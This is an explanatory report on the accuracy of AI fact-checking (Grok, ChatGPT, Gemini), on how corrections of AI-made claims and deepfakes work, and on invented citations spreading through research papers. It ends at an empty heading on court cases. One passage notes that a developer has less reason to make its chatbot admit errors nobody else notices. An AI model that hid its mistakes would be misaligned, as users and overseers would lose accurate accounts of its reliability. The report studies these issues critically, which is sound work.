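Grok's record in such cases is poor. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), an analysis of about 130,000 posts, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers about footage of the June 2025 war. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, investigated a false claim from the same war that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. The Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both confirmed the claim, and six days after it appeared, 6 of 11 leading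 chatbots still repeated it as fact. Someone who checked Grok's answer against Perplexity's would have found that they agreed, presumably because both had drawn on the same false reports.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, lists later failures by Grok on the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, the killing of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and US strikes on Iran. X's head of product has publicly corrected the chatbot. Mantzarlis advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving stories, though he thinks its assessments may be right more often than wrong overall and may improve over time.

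Chatbots had more to check after the US and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes far more manipulated content in the war that followed than in earlier conflicts. Also in February, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini about claims it was investigating, just before it published its own findings. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok and ChatGPT both said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. Grok also mistook an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances belonging to a Jewish charity in London for a photograph of a real arson attack.

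Full Fact asked the chatbots again after publishing. Every chatbot that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real now rejected it, but Grok still accepted a faked image of people linking hands around a power plant in Iran. In another case, Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously, but that the charity had used a channel meant for developers, which differs from ordinary ChatGPT. It added that giving the chatbot links to posts, instead of the images or videos themselves, affected the results. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. X did not reply.

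OpenAI's point about links is fair, since a chatbot that can't access a video has no reliable way to identify what it shows. Google's retest is less convincing. It took place after Full Fact had published its articles, so it can't show how the website would have answered before then. One of the three models was also from Google's newest generation at the time. Testing through a developer channel doesn't necessarily make a chatbot look worse either, because Renault and colleagues found that it made Grok look better.

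### How often do chatbots get the news wrong?

Full Fact counted 39 errors, but there is no total number of answers to compare them with. NewsGuard calculates a rate by regularly asking leading chatbots about ten false claims that are spreading online and recording how often the chatbots repeat them. The rate was 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). In January 2026 it was a little over 28%, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

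Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that the rise between 2024 and 2025 came after companies updated their chatbots to decline fewer questions and to search the web, so it doesn't mean that the models had become less capable. Chatbots that answer more questions have more chances to repeat a falsehood, and when they search for a new rumour, they may find mostly the sites spreading it.

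These rates don't measure how chatbots handle true claims, because NewsGuard tests only false ones, and chooses claims that are already fooling people. About half of the claims people question on X are probably true. Among posts that received a clear verdict, Grok rated 51.4% true. Wack and Warren gave a sample of 600 requests to a Perplexity model, which matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This is only a rough check, because two chatbots can give the same wrong answer, as happened with the Chinese cargo planes.

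### Grok and the crowd

X also corrects posts through its Community Notes programme, in which volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under a post only if raters who have tended to disagree in the past agree that it is helpful. This makes the notes slow. Bobek and colleagues found that the first visible note on a post typically appeared 21 hours after the post.

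It also makes them rare. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 questioned posts that Wack and Warren examined displayed a note, so Grok gave about thirty answers for every post with one. Without Grok, most people who asked would have had no verdict on the post.

Displayed Community Notes also never confirm that a post is accurate, because X's rules prevent it from showing notes that do. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the questioned posts. Professional fact-checkers seldom confirm claims either. Only 8% of their verdicts in a large collection that Wack and Warren analysed were "true". If DeVerna and colleagues' participants are typical, and most of the benefit of a fact-check lies in getting people to believe true things, Grok is providing useful confirmation that Community Notes and professional fact-checkers mostly don't.

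However, Grok sometimes confirms posts that are wrong. Wack and Warren's figures imply that when Grok gave a clear verdict on posts displaying a note that called them misleading, it rated about a fifth of them as true. In 37% of these cases, the verdict didn't contradict the note, because the note objected to something like missing context, not the main claim. In the rest, either Grok or the volunteers had probably made a mistake, but the data don't show which.

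Volunteers began writing fewer notes around the time that Grok arrived. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, Zhou and Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project what would have happened without it. Requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection in the three months after the launch. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes. They speculate that people may be using chatbots as a substitute, but say their data don't show that Grok caused the drop.

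For now, the timing is best treated as a coincidence. Three months is a short period for projecting a trend, and these three included a presidential inauguration, which may have kept volunteers unusually busy. Other changes at X that spring could also have produced the same pattern. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more requests to Grok later received fewer or more notes. This is slight evidence against Grok directly replacing notes, but volunteers could still have lost interest in the programme as a whole.

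Chatbot and crowd fact-checks are also becoming less distinct. X has let AI programs write Community Notes since September 2025, and Indicator found that they wrote about 18% of the notes rated helpful in early January 2026, up from 11% in December. These notes still have to satisfy human raters. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports a field test of such notes in which researchers instructed the model to write for people with different viewpoints and to cite at least one link. Most of Grok's replies don't include a link.

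### Better informed, or falsely certain?

A rough calculation from He and colleagues' first experiment supports the view that the checks do more good than harm. Suppose a chatbot gives only "true" and "false" verdicts, and a share *a* of them are right, for true and false headlines alike. If people react as those participants did, the gap between their trust in true and false headlines changes by

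(0.93 + 0.78) × *a* − (0.96 + 0.45) × (1 − *a*)

The gap widens by 1.4 points on the five-point scale when 90% of the chatbot's verdicts are right, and by almost 0.8 when 70% are. Real chatbots also give uncertain verdicts, and people may react differently to one that errs more often, but on these figures a chatbot would have to be wrong more than half the time before it left people worse off.

The calculation assumes that errors occur at random, but they cluster in the first hours of wars, attacks and killings, when false claims can do the most damage and readers have the fewest other sources. On those stories, the share of right answers could easily fall below half, whatever it is over a full year. The mistakes also spread differently from ordinary rumours. Someone who hears a rumour from a stranger may look for a second opinion, but Grok's verdict is supposed to be that second opinion,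 and many people will not check it further.

People also stop checking sooner if they like the answer. Those who repeated Grok's account of the Gaza photograph had no reason to ask Perplexity as well. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, people who chose to look at ChatGPT's fact-checks were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines than those who didn't look, even when ChatGPT had correctly judged the headlines false. This doesn't show that looking caused the belief, because people may have looked up headlines they already believed. But it suggests that some people consult a fact-checker hoping for support, and ignore it if they get none.

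On present evidence, these checks probably inform people more than they mislead them when journalists or fact-checkers have already investigated the claim. For a new photograph or video from a conflict, the documented failures are frequent enough that a verdict from Grok deserves little weight unless it links to someone who has traced the image. When the Indian fact-checking site Alt News asked Grok whether it was a dependable source for fact-checks, it replied that it was "not a fully dependable standalone source".

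## Whether a correction undoes a false claim made by an AI

People who believed a chatbot's wrong answer may still be influenced by it after it is corrected. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, the tendency to keep reasoning from a false claim after a clear correction. They found it decades before chatbots existed, and only a few experiments have looked for it in claims that people think came from an AI.

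### The warehouse fire

The classic experiment uses an invented news story about a fire in a stationery warehouse. Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published the original version in 1988. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, adapted it for 64 students at the University of Michigan, who read 13 short messages about the investigation and could not reread earlier ones. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that a closet contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. A later message from a police investigator corrected this, explaining that the closet had actually been empty. One group read the correction in the sixth message and the other in the twelfth. The third group, the control, read from the start that the closet was empty.

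After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions and why an insurer might refuse to pay.

| Average per student | Corrected at once | Corrected later | Never told of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fit carelessly stored materials | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Mentions of the paint or gas as if they were there | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
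| Share who remembered the correction | 91% | 100% | – |

Both corrected groups relied on the paint and gas far more than the control group did, although nearly all the students in them remembered the correction. Correcting the claim at once worked no better than correcting it later. This was a surprise, because many psychologists had attributed the effect to conclusions that people draw before they see the correction and then fail to revise. Students who read the correction in the next message had hardly any time to draw such conclusions.

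Even students in the control group, who had never heard of the paint or gas, mentioned them about once on average, presumably as a guess, so it is easy to overstate the effect without that baseline. *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* reports that about 30% of participants in one of Wilkes and Leatherbarrow's experiments kept relying on the false claim, compared with over 90% who mentioned the materials at least once in a study by Johnson and Seifert. Some of that 90% would probably have mentioned the materials even if they had never heard the claim.

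The 1992 experiment had no group that read the false claim without a correction, so it couldn't show how much the correction helped. Connor Desai and Reimers included such a group when they reran a version of the story online with 78 Americans (*Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, 2018). People who read the correction mentioned the paint and gas much less often than people who did not. Corrections therefore reduce a false claim's influence, but they usually leave people more influenced than if they had never seen the claim.

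### Two explanations

One explanation is that readers build a mental model of an event, in which one part explains another. The paint and gas explain the explosions and the toxic fumes. A correction removes the paint and gas from the model but leaves the explosions unexplained, so people go back to the only explanation they have.

Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, found two results that support this idea. People kept using the discredited information when it could explain the fire, but not when the story mentioned it only in passing. They also relied on it less when the correction included another plausible cause. Connor Desai and Reimers tried to repeat the second result by adding evidence of arson to the correction, but it was not clearly better than a plain correction. Their groups of 21 and 25 people were too small to settle whether the added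 evidence helps.

The other explanation is that the claim and its correction compete in memory. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes the effect as occurring when people retrieve the claim but not the correction. The high recall figures in the table don't rule this out. A student may remember the correction when asked whether any message contradicted another, but not think of it when asked about toxic fumes.

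In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite several experiments in which corrections worked better when they repeated the false claim. The researchers suggest that the repetition helps readers notice the conflict between the claim and the correction and update what they believe. It may also link the two in memory, so that thinking of the claim brings the correction to mind.

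Both explanations may be right, and they lead to compatible advice. A good correction names the false claim and says what is true instead. A reader who learns only that Grok was wrong about the photograph of the girl in Gaza still doesn't know where it was taken. If the correction also gives the true location, the reader has an answer to replace Grok's.

### Correcting an article by ChatGPT

In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect also occurs when a claim is attributed to AI. American adults read a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article and the researchers edited it. The byline was "Alex Kennedy" for some participants and "ChatGPT" for others. A control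 group read about the retirement of a fictional radio host.

After a one-minute word puzzle, everyone rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 0 to 10. One statement was that lower taxes for corporations and high earners would ultimately benefit all of society. The researchers used the average rating to measure how much people relied on the article.

In the first experiment, with 603 people, the article raised agreement under either byline. Three further groups read the ChatGPT version with an addition:

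- a passage beforehand about the strengths of AI
- a passage beforehand warning that AI can be biased and make things up
- ChatGPT's own disclaimer afterwards, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

None of these significantly changed how much people relied on the article. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were nearly six times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one, and the figures for the other two passages were about the same.

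The warning reduced people's trust in AI-generated information in general but left them about as persuaded by what the AI had written. The researchers suggest that people didn't know enough economics to find the flaws, so even though they were suspicious, they didn't know which claims to reject.

For the second experiment, with 620 people, Spearing and colleagues made the article easier to refute. It now contained seven misleading arguments, including one about a non-existent professor whose research, presented at a non-existent conference, linked tax incentives to a 30% rise in innovation and patents. The control group read only three neutral sentences about economics.

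One group read a longer warning beforehand that AI tools can invent experts, statistics and studies. Another read a 77-word debunking afterwards, meaning a correction that explains what is false and why. It stated that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and that the evidence was largely incorrect, and it listed common criticisms of the theory. A third group read both.

The table shows how much of the article's influence remained in each group. The percentages are calculated from the researchers' test statistics, assuming the groups were equal in size, which they nearly were.

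| What readers of the ChatGPT version also saw | Influence left | Different from the control group? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | Yes |
| Warning about AI beforehand | 70% | Yes |
| Debunking afterwards | 57% | Yes |
| Both | 24% | Not significantly |

The debunking reduced reliance by a modest 0.36 standard deviations. Spearing and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average of 0.82 for corrections of all kinds, and note that their debunking was short and didn't answer every argument. The warning's effect, 0.25 standard deviations, was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The debunking and warning groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the study doesn't show that debunking works better than a warning.

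Spearing and colleagues write that the combination eliminated the article's influence, but their evidence for this is weak. The Bayes factor was 2.11, so the results were only about twice as likely if no influence remained as if some did. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now be about 68% sure that no influence remained. The test statistics are compatible with anything from no remaining influence to a little over half. If 24% remained, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about seven times in ten.

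The debunking may also have worked partly by adding new arguments. It included the criticism that trickle-down policies mostly benefit the wealthy, which could lower someone's agreement with tax cuts even if they still believed in the invented professor. Asking people whether tax incentives had raised patent filings would have better tested whether they still accepted the false evidence.

### Does an AI byline make a false claim weaker?

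Spearing and colleagues found no significant difference between the two bylines in either experiment. Their Bayes factors favoured no difference by about 2.5 to 1 in the first and 3 to 1 in the second. But both times the ChatGPT version persuaded people slightly more than the human one, and pooling the two results gives a p-value of roughly 0.06. The experiments therefore don't support the idea that people discount a false argument because an AI made it. However, the human byline, Alex Kennedy, was only a name, and a well-known economist might have persuaded more people than either byline did.

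The debunking alone did not significantly lower trust in AI-generated information, even though participants had just learned that an article by ChatGPT was largely wrong. By contrast, people who watched a forecasting model make mistakes showed algorithm aversion. They saw a series of errors and had money at stake, whereas the participants in the ChatGPT study read about one bad article and may have blamed its errors on the topic or on whoever had asked for it.

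### When the chatbot corrects itself

A chatbot can also correct its own mistake. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared this self-correction with corrections from other sources. They recruited 120 people to talk for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After small talk about topics such as favourite foods, Drew made a false claim about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim on a seven-point scale, chatted a little more, and then received a correction from Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or a webpage.

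| Source of the correction | Drop in belief | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Webpage | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The drops in belief did not differ significantly, but people rated Drew as more trustworthy and more expert if it had corrected itself. Some of them took the correction as a sign of honesty. One participant who had heard the correction from Dr. Kerry instead decided that Drew had been friendly to hide that it was lying.

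Everyone in the experiment received a correction, so the results can't show exactly how much the corrections reduced belief in the false statement. Belief fell most among the people who had held it most strongly. Some of this would happen without a correction, because people who give an extreme answer once often give a more moderate one the next time. But a drop of nearly three points is large enough that the corrections probably caused most of it.

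The similarity of the three drops also doesn't prove that the methods are equally effective. By Sen and Lee's figures, Dr. Kerry's correction could plausibly have been as much as one point better than Drew's, or more than half a point worse.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction protected Drew's credibility while the other corrections damaged it. But participants rated Drew only at the end, so there is no rating from before the error. Drew's credibility may have fallen in all three groups, but least in the one where it corrected itself, or it may have risen in that group. Drew corrected itself in a conversation, asking for the participant's reasoning and then presenting evidence, so these participants saw it handle a question well just before they rated it. In the other groups, someone else gave that explanation. An experiment in which Drew corrected another chatbot's mistake would help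 to separate the benefit of admitting a mistake from the benefit of explaining something clearly.

The analysis also covers fewer people than the 120 recruited. Sen and Lee report their main tests as F(2, 99), where 99 is the number of people minus the number of groups. With three groups, the analysis must have included 102 people. The other statistics fit groups of 33, 33 and 36. Losing 18 people would matter if, for example, people annoyed with Drew were more likely to drop out of one group than another.

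Self-correction also seemed to work better for people who had told Drew more about themselves. The correlation was 0.38 among about 33 people, and Sen and Lee looked at eight possible predictors, so the finding needs repeating in a larger sample.

Sen and Lee cite research by Freitag and colleagues in which retractions by news media made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced their trust. This is compatible with the finding about Drew, because a source that admits a mistake can lose more trust than if it had stayed silent, but less than if someone else had exposed the mistake. A developer who thinks nobody else will notice an error therefore has less reason to make its chatbot admit it.

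Keeping users' trust after a chatbot makes an error isn't always good for them. Someone who has just learned that Drew was wrong about spinach has a reason to check its next statement about nutrition. If Drew's self-correction leaves them trusting it more than its accuracy justifies, they are more likely to believe its next false claim, even though the correction fixed the first false belief.

### Deepfakes that people know are fake

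Deepfakes are videos in which AI makes someone appear to say or do something they never did. Although AI makes the video, viewers attribute the words to the person on screen. Deepfakes are an extreme test of whether people can set a claim aside, because a faked confession is no evidence of guilt, whereas an article by ChatGPT may contain sound arguments even though an AI wrote it.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched a fictional local official, John Carter, appear to admit taking a bribe. They then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning impossible to say. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words.

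In the first experiment, people who had read beforehand that the video was a deepfake still gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. Of the 52 people who agreed that the video was fake, 28 nevertheless judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it.

The second experiment added an unaltered video with the same script, and a general warning that deepfakes exist:

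| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, deepfake | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Deepfakes exist" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

The control group's average was −0.29, so the specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect. The general warning removed nearly as much, but it did not make people more likely to think the deepfake was fake. It also made them doubt the real video, just as a general AI label can make readers doubt true claims. The specific warning lowered the guilt rating even when it was false, because it appeared before the real video. A guilty politician could exploit this by calling a genuine recording a deepfake.

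In the third experiment, a fake video showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Half of the 30 people who read the warning and accepted that the video was fake still believed the confession because of the video.

These warnings came before the video, so the experiments tested whether people could disregard something they were about to see, not whether a later correction would work. The setting was also invented, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have been unsure how to treat a fictional character in a fictional deepfake. Someone might judge Carter within the story, as they would judge a villain in a film. The warnings also didn't say that Carter was innocent, so participants could believe that the video was fake and still suspect that the accusation was true.

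Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found much the same in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run crash. Most of them then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a politician as the driver. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had seen no video. The researchers attribute this partly to a gap in people's mental model of the crash, because without the accusation they don't know who was driving.

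In the second of these experiments, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The unflattering introduction made people less likely to think the politician guilty. But even combined with the warning, it only halved the video's effect, compared with showing the video with the doctor introduction and no warning.

In 2021, Hameleers and colleagues tested corrections that followed deepfakes of real politicians, with over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Petrova (2026) describes the study in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the people who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate politician Sybrand Buma seemed to attack immigrants.

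Most viewers found the videos hard to believe but still thought less of the politicians afterwards, especially viewers who had supported those politicians. A point-by-point fact-check straight after the video made viewers believe it even less, but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

The fact-check may have failed because few people had believed the video, so there was little false belief to correct. Viewers' lower opinion of Pelosi may have come from an unpleasant association, which evidence about the video's authenticity would not remove. The recovery is encouraging, but people already knew a lot about these politicians and could fall back on that knowledge. A false claim about an unknown person might last longer. Clark and Lewandowsky tested people immediately, so their results don't show how long the videos' influence lasted.

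### Corrections that never arrive

The researchers in these experiments showed participants the corrections. Outside experiments, many people who see an error never see its correction. Sen and Lee note that retractions on webpages often fail to reach those who saw the original mistake.

Corrections are harder to deliver when the error came from a chatbot. A newspaper can print a correction where its regular readers will find it, but a chatbot's mistake may exist only in one person's private conversation. A fact-checker who finds a chatbot giving a wrong answer has no way to find the people who received it. Grok's replies on X are public, but Community Notes are slow. By the time a note appears under the original post, people may have shared a screenshot of the reply elsewhere, and the note will not appear with the screenshot. Errors can also remain in documents long after the chatbot has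 stopped making them.

If a correction reaches a share *r* of the people who saw a claim and removes a share *e* of the claim's influence on each of them, it removes roughly *r* × *e* of the total influence. Spearing and colleagues' debunking removed about 43% of the article's influence, so if it reached one reader in five, it would remove less than 9% of the total. Adding the warning about AI for those same readers would raise this to about 15%, but showing the debunking alone to half the readers would remove over 21%.

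The people who see a correction may also be those who need it least. Zhou and Shen (2024) argue in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* that people tend to avoid or dismiss corrections that threaten a belief they value. Their article is theoretical, but the argument would fit people who welcomed Grok's answer about the photograph from Gaza.

Self-correction has an advantage because it can happen in the same conversation as the mistake. Drew corrected itself within minutes, while the participant was still there. A chatbot correcting an error a week later would need a way to contact the user, or would have to wait for them to return.

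### The missing experiment

None of these experiments shows whether a false claim is easier or harder to correct when people think an AI made it. Spearing and colleagues varied the byline, but only readers of the ChatGPT version received a correction, and participants answered the questions about a minute after the last text they read. Sen and Lee corrected everyone, but the mistake always came from a chatbot. Hameleers and colleagues followed people for a week, but the false claims in their study seemed to come from politicians.

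The missing experiment would give people the same false claim from either an AI or a human, then correct it for half of each group. A separate group would never see the claim. Some weeks later, the researchers would ask questions whose answers reveal whether people still rely on the claim, as the questions about the warehouse fire did. The claim would have to be harmless, since half of the people who saw it would go uncorrected for weeks.

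Such a study would also have to be large. Suppose a correction reduces reliance by 0.36 standard deviations when the source is an AI, as in Spearing and colleagues' study, but by only half as much when the source is human. Researchers would need nearly 1,000 people in each of the four main groups at the final test to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Spearing and colleagues had about 100 per group.

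The delay could change the result in either direction. People may forget that the claim came from an AI, and any effect of the source would then disappear. They may also forget the correction sooner than the claim, so a correction that works after a minute could fail after a month. The effects of the conspiracy debunkings by Costello and colleagues lasted for two months, but a conversation tailored to one person may have a more lasting effect than 77 words of text.

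## How AI errors survive in documents, search results and later models

A developer may need only days to stop a chatbot from making an error, but by then people may have copied the error into articles, court filings and research papers. If the copies don't mention AI, readers have no label to make them doubt the claim. A later search may also return several copies, which can look like separate pieces of evidence.

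Suppose a chatbot tells a reporter that a town's bridge opened in 1911, when it opened in 1921. She puts the date in a newspaper article without mentioning the chatbot. A travel blogger copies it from the newspaper, and a student copies it from the blog into a thesis that goes online. Someone then asks a second chatbot, which searches the web, finds three pages that agree, and answers "1911" with links to them.

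All three pages depend on one mistake, so the blog and the thesis add no evidence. If one source would raise a reader's belief in the date from 50% to 80%, three equally good and independent sources would raise it to over 98%. A reader who mistakes the pages for independent sources will be almost certain of the wrong date. Correcting the first chatbot will not change any of the three pages.

### An article that nobody wrote

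In December 2025, the education researcher Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, saw a submitted manuscript that cited an article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026), he describes searching for the title and finding it again with a different journal, a different year and a co-author, Nelli Piattoeva. Williamson had written with Piattoeva, which made the reference more believable.

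Tay reports in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that the article had 43 citations on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. Google Scholar can list a work it has never found if other papers cite it. This is useful for books that exist only in print, but it also gives an invented article an entry and a citation count.

Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article. It replied that the article existed and gave as evidence a page from another journal that had merely cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post in which the supposed authors had exposed it. A correction can therefore help a chatbot that searches the web, but only if the search finds the correction.

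An AI may not have made the original mistake. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Tay suspects that people garbled or misremembered a real title. However, the two versions Williamson describes are supposedly from 2021 and 2022, so a paper from 2019 could not have cited either. That paper may have cited an earlier version, or its date may be wrong, which Tay considers possible because the citing papers come from very poor sources.

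No single correction can remove the article from the literature, because each journal would have to correct its own papers. Williamson told *The Observer* in March 2026 that the article had a "life of its own", according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026).

People can spread an invented reference without help from AI. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes an article called "The art of writing a scientific article" that had almost 400 citations, although neither it nor its journal existed. Harzing explains in *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) that someone made up the reference to illustrate the publisher Elsevier's reference format. It then got into real papers, mainly through careless writing and checking.

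### A nonsense phrase that reached the models

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. Gizmodo traces it to two 1950s papers printed in columns. The software that later digitised them joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next. A translation error then put the phrase into some Iranian papers, according to Mind Matters' *A brand new type of glitch*.

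Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that a chemist pointed out the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where people comment on published research. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so it can't have caused the first cases. By February 2025, Retraction Watch had found nearly two dozen articles containing the phrase. One was a 2024 paper whose senior author was an editor at Elsevier, and the publisher said it was "content" with the wording. Mind Matters counts 22 papers, of which journals had retracted one and corrected another.

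The phrase also entered language models through their training data. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call it a "digital fossil" that is almost impossible to remove. Its presence in models is good evidence that an error can pass from documents into models, but much weaker evidence that researchers then got the phrase from models, since they could also have copied it from earlier papers or repeated the translation error.

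### How many research papers cite invented work?

The largest estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references in academic databases. Some real references fail such a search because the work is obscure or the title is misspelled, so the researchers used the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the failures above it. Their data ended in August 2025, and they projected the trend to the end of the year.

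*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares Zhao and colleagues' method with a stricter test that Topaz and colleagues used in *The Lancet*. Topaz and colleagues examined only references with an identifying number that databases can look up. They counted a reference as fabricated if the number led to a different work and the title could not be found in major databases.

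Other researchers checked fewer papers but did more of the work by hand. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), written for *Nature*, describes a check of the 100 most suspicious publications in a random sample. *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (Veerbeek, 2026) covers researchers at Dutch universities, and *When Citations Lead Nowhere* (Han, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) covers papers on AI in education and related fields.

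| Count | Material | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2.5 million papers in four archives | About 147,000 invented references in 2025 | Estimates a total without identifying each fake |
| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million biomedical papers | 1 paper in 277 in early 2026, up from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 | Omits references without an identifying number |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from 2025 | At least 65, or about 1 in 60 | Covers five large publishers |
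| Veerbeek | 136,471 Dutch articles since 2023 | 208 articles; recently 1 in 200 | Omits articles with only one untraceable reference |
| Han and colleagues | Over 3,200 papers, 2023 to 2025 | 69 papers, or about 1 in 46 | Some untraceable works may exist |

The two largest counts are further apart than they appear in the table. Both cover PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references there were invented by August 2025. The papers in their sample have about 51 references each, which works out to nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found 57 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, according to Lin (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese interview with Topaz.

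Much of that gap probably comes from the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. An invented article has no real identifying number, so many fake references may be listed without any number at all. Practical Neurology notes that the audit estimated how many of its detections were right, but not how many fakes it missed. Zhao and colleagues' excess could include other kinds of untraceable reference that became more common after 2022. They call their estimate conservative, but the true figure may well lie between the two estimates.

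Both studies found a steep rise, and so did smaller ones. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 invented references in the 2026 proceedings of a computing education conference, up from 3 the year before.

Neither large study proves that an AI invented any particular reference. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, as possible causes. But Zhao and colleagues found more untraceable references in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI, so AI is a likely cause of much of the rise.

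The rise may not last. A late-November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggests that invented references "may be a thing of the past". The counts above can't confirm this because they stop in early 2026. Topaz told Lin that biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so many papers from early 2026 came from authors using the chatbots of mid-2025.

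### Why the references get through, and what happens afterwards

Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology papers from an early online version to a journal and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version. If some of the references counted as invented were real works missing from the databases, journals would have had no reason to remove them, and the true rate for invented references would be lower.

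Invented references are hard to spot because they often combine real authors, real journals and plausible titles. Most affected papers also contain only a few invented references among many genuine ones. Topaz became interested in the problem after a chatbot put an invented reference into a commentary he was writing. He missed it when he checked the references, but the journal's editor caught it.

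Software can help find faulty references, but it also flags many real ones. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 71 real references and 33 faulty ones, some of them invented. The most sensitive checker caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 of the real ones. At that rate, if three of 1,000 ordinary references were invented, it would flag about 500 real ones along with the three fakes. Veerbeek's team had a similar problem. Fewer than one in ten of the references they examined by hand were invented.

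Topaz told Lin that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers in his audit. Many of the papers were recent, so journals had had little time to act, and some journals presumably didn't know about the errors.

Naddaf and Quill describe one AI error that was corrected. ChatGPT suggested a garbled reference to a paper by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, and the reference ended up in an article in the *International Dental Journal*. Cabanac received an automatic notification of the citation from Google Scholar and didn't recognise the title. He reported it on PubPeer in January 2026, and by March the journal had replaced it with a reference to his real paper. Nobody would have received that notification if the reference had named only invented authors.

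A co-author of the dental article said the bad reference did not affect its conclusions. That is possible, because a statement with an invented reference may still be true. These counts measure how often researchers cite evidence that doesn't exist, not how many readers came to believe something false.

### Invented cases in court

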